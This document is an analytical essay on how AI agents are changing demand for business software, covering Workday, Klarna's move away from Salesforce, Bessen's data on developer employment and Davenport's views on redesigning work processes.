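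The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn't Over For Workday* says AI is unlikely to completely replace applications like Workday, where companies keep key information about employees and financial transactions, but may limit their growth. It reports that some Workday customers already use AI agents. Growth would likely slow because a customer whose own agent can read the personnel records and prepare the staffing report has less reason to buy Workday's agent, or its next module, for the same job. Workday would keep the customer but lose the extra sale, and a retention figure would not show the loss.

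Workday seems to have accepted that people will reach its records through AI, including AI made by other companies. In October it made Sana, an AI interface it had acquired for about $1.1 billion, the starting screen for its platform, and introduced agents that carry out routine personnel, finance and IT processes in the background. It also announced a partnership to connect Anthropic's Claude with Sana's agents and Workday's data. This is close to the separation of screens from records that Nadella recommends. Rowe still forecasts subscription growth of about 11 per cent for the next financial year. The forecast includes sales that management is still trying to make, but contracts already signed give it some support.

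### What Klarna replaced

In March 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, wrote that "we did not replace SaaS with an LLM". He had told investors in August 2024 that Klarna had shut down Salesforce. Because Klarna worked closely with OpenAI, many people concluded that a language model now did the job, and Klarna looked like proof that AI could replace business software. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, publicly questioned the decision. Siemiatkowski wrote that the episode had left him "tremendously embarrassed".

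The trade publication CX Today had already reported that Klarna replaced Salesforce with several other bought programs for its customer records, moved its personnel records to Deel, and kept Slack, Salesforce's messaging service. Klarna also built a system of its own. Its knowledge of its customers, staff and goals was scattered over many applications, and it had used AI to find which data were valuable, duplicated or contradictory. According to Runtime's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS*, it then moved the data into graph databases, which store the links between records along with the records, and used language models to build an application that lets employees ask questions in ordinary language.

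AI sorted Klarna's data and gave staff a new way to reach it, but the data stayed in a database. Siemiatkowski also said auditing, version histories and control over who can see what were essential and had been scattered too. He wanted firmer shared records and fewer suppliers. ITPro reported that he did not expect the end of Salesforce or think other companies were likely to copy Klarna.

The people telling this story had something to gain from it. Klarna was preparing to sell its shares to the public and stood to benefit from a reputation for using AI well. Runtime's account of the new system relies on Emil Eifrem, whose company, Neo4j, supplied the database. But Siemiatkowski's correction is more credible because it made Klarna look less advanced than the rumour had.

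The other documented replacements in 2025 and 2026 differ in who wrote the new software, but most of them end with software:

| Case | What the firm gave up | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, customer records | Salesforce's application | Other bought software, and an in-house system on a bought database |
| Klarna, personnel | Its previous system | Deel, also bought |
| Hong Kong electronics company | Rented business software of every kind | Programs written by coding agents |
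| Security teams leaving Splunk | Storage of raw logs with one vendor | Cheap storage and newer detection tools |
| Microsoft's cloud-network faults | Agents, for 45% of faults | Plain code |

Klarna and the security teams moved business from some vendors to others, while the Hong Kong customer took the work in-house. Microsoft moved work from agents to ordinary code. No firm in the table deleted a system of record and relied on an agent to store the transactions.

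These cases are a biased sample. The press covers a managing director who rebuilds a whole company's software, but not a firm that lets a $30-a-month subscription lapse because Claude now searches its documents. Agents have probably replaced a fair number of small programs like this, which hold no shared record, and press reports would miss nearly all of them. Published accounts also seldom cover a long enough period to include a reversal. Klarna's correction came only seven months after its original claim, and it changed the account of what had happened without reversing the decision to leave Salesforce.

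### Whether demand for software can be satisfied

Even if firms get software from more places, someone still has to specify it, test it and keep it running. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, examined whether human developers still do this work. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, a report dated 31 March, Bessen (2026) counted a record 2.5 million software developers employed in the United States in February, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

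Developers had also become more productive. Bessen divided the national output of software, adjusted for prices, by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. But total output was growing by about 9.3 per cent a year, so firms needed more developers even though each produced more.

The number of developers rises as long as output grows faster than output per developer. If output grows by 9.3 per cent a year and output per developer by 3.9 per cent, employment grows by about 5 per cent. If output per developer grows by 6.0 per cent instead, employment grows by about 3 per cent. That two-point drop is similar in size to the three-point drop that Federal Reserve economists attribute to AI. Bessen calls his recent figures only suggestive, since they cover three years, and February 2026 was before the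 year's strongest coding models came out.

Bessen finds it hard to see why a 50 per cent improvement in productivity should cost jobs, given that output per developer rose 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025 while employment grew. But the speed of the improvement matters. Total output, growing at 9.3 per cent a year, takes about four and a half years to rise by half. If developers became 50 per cent more productive within two years and output kept growing at that rate, firms would need about a fifth fewer of them. Cheaper software would make demand grow faster, and Bessen's argument depends on how much faster.

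His warning is based on the history of cloth. During the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour from weaving, the price of cloth fell sharply, and people bought so much more of it that the mills kept hiring for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, textiles were already in use beyond clothing, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Further automation then cut jobs. The same happened in steel and cars.

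It is hard to measure how much software firms could use. As programs get cheaper, it becomes worth automating processes with fewer cases, as Alderson's example of the neglected spreadsheets suggests, and most firms have many of these. Agents also use programs themselves. But a furniture maker has only so many kinds of order, bill and leave request, and once a program handles each of them, the firm has no use for a cheaper one. Further demand would then have to come from new kinds of product. Bessen expects that, for the near future, people will keep designing these products and checking that they work, but he says that employment could also fall if AI produced software without human labour. The number of people in the occupation that the statistics call "computer programmer" has been declining for decades, while the number of developers has grown.

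Mill workers lost their jobs once people had all the cloth they wanted, but people kept wearing cloth. If demand for software levelled off in the same way, firms would keep using all the programs they had. Most of the loss would fall on the people who write software and on any vendor that needed to keep growing.

### Why few firms have redesigned their work

Firms can buy more software without changing how they work. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, wrote the first article and book on business process re-engineering, the movement that made Ford's abolition of the invoice famous. In *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*, he agrees that firms have to rebuild processes to gain much from AI. He thinks they can gain the most from rebuilding broad processes such as "procure-to-pay", which runs from ordering varnish to paying for it.

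His evidence that redesign pays varies in quality. A 2025 McKinsey survey found that redesigning workflows was the factor most closely associated with value from AI, but well-run firms may be better at both, and McKinsey sells advice on redesign. He also quotes an account of a field experiment in which start-ups that rebuilt whole workflows around AI earned 90 per cent more revenue than equally equipped ones that mainly sped up single tasks. The experiment is much better evidence than the survey, but start-ups, like the new factories that electrified first, have few existing processes to replace, so the result may not hold for established firms.

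According to Davenport, most established firms, particularly in the United States, don't know what their processes are, who is responsible for them or how well they work, so they have trouble before they even start a redesign. Putting a new process in place takes far more effort than designing it, because staff need new systems and skills and have to change their habits. For a major process that crosses departments, this can take many months and cost many millions of dollars. It can still fail because of office politics or because one component doesn't work.

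Many smaller firms would save too little from a redesign to justify its cost. If each of the furniture maker's 20,000 bills a year costs $4 in clerks' time, it spends $80,000 a year on invoices. A $1 million redesign that eliminated this expense would take more than 12 years to pay for itself. Coding agents reduce the cost of new systems, but not the cost of persuading warehouse staff to work differently.

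Davenport remembers that in the 1990s several companies he knew said they were re-engineering when they were only laying people off. He sees the same thing now and calls it "AI washing", since dismissing staff and crediting AI is much easier than changing the work. A company that announces job cuts and an AI strategy on the same day may have rebuilt nothing, so the cuts don't show that AI has taken over its processes, and the next year's results don't show what a real redesign would have earned. Davenport advises Deloitte, a consulting firm that also has an interest in redesign, and he complains that firms do too little of it. Payroll figures can't disprove that complaint.

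The share of companies reporting that AI has any effect on their operating profit has not grown either. It was 37 per cent in *The state of AI in 2026*, the survey that McKinsey published in August, the same as before, even though models had improved and their use had spread. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has long argued that productivity lags while companies rebuild their processes and rises once they finish. That would explain the flat figure, but it could also be flat because companies are doing little rebuilding. A second flat year would make it less likely that companies are halfway through rebuilding and would support Davenport's account.

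The 37 per cent figure is also a crude measure, because managers report it themselves and a firm that saved a few thousand dollars counts the same as one that halved its costs. The gains could therefore be growing while the share stays the same. Competition can also hide them. If every furniture maker cut the cost of handling a bill from $4 to $1, they would soon pass the saving on in cheaper cabinets, and a survey of their profits would show no effect even though most of the clerks' work had gone.
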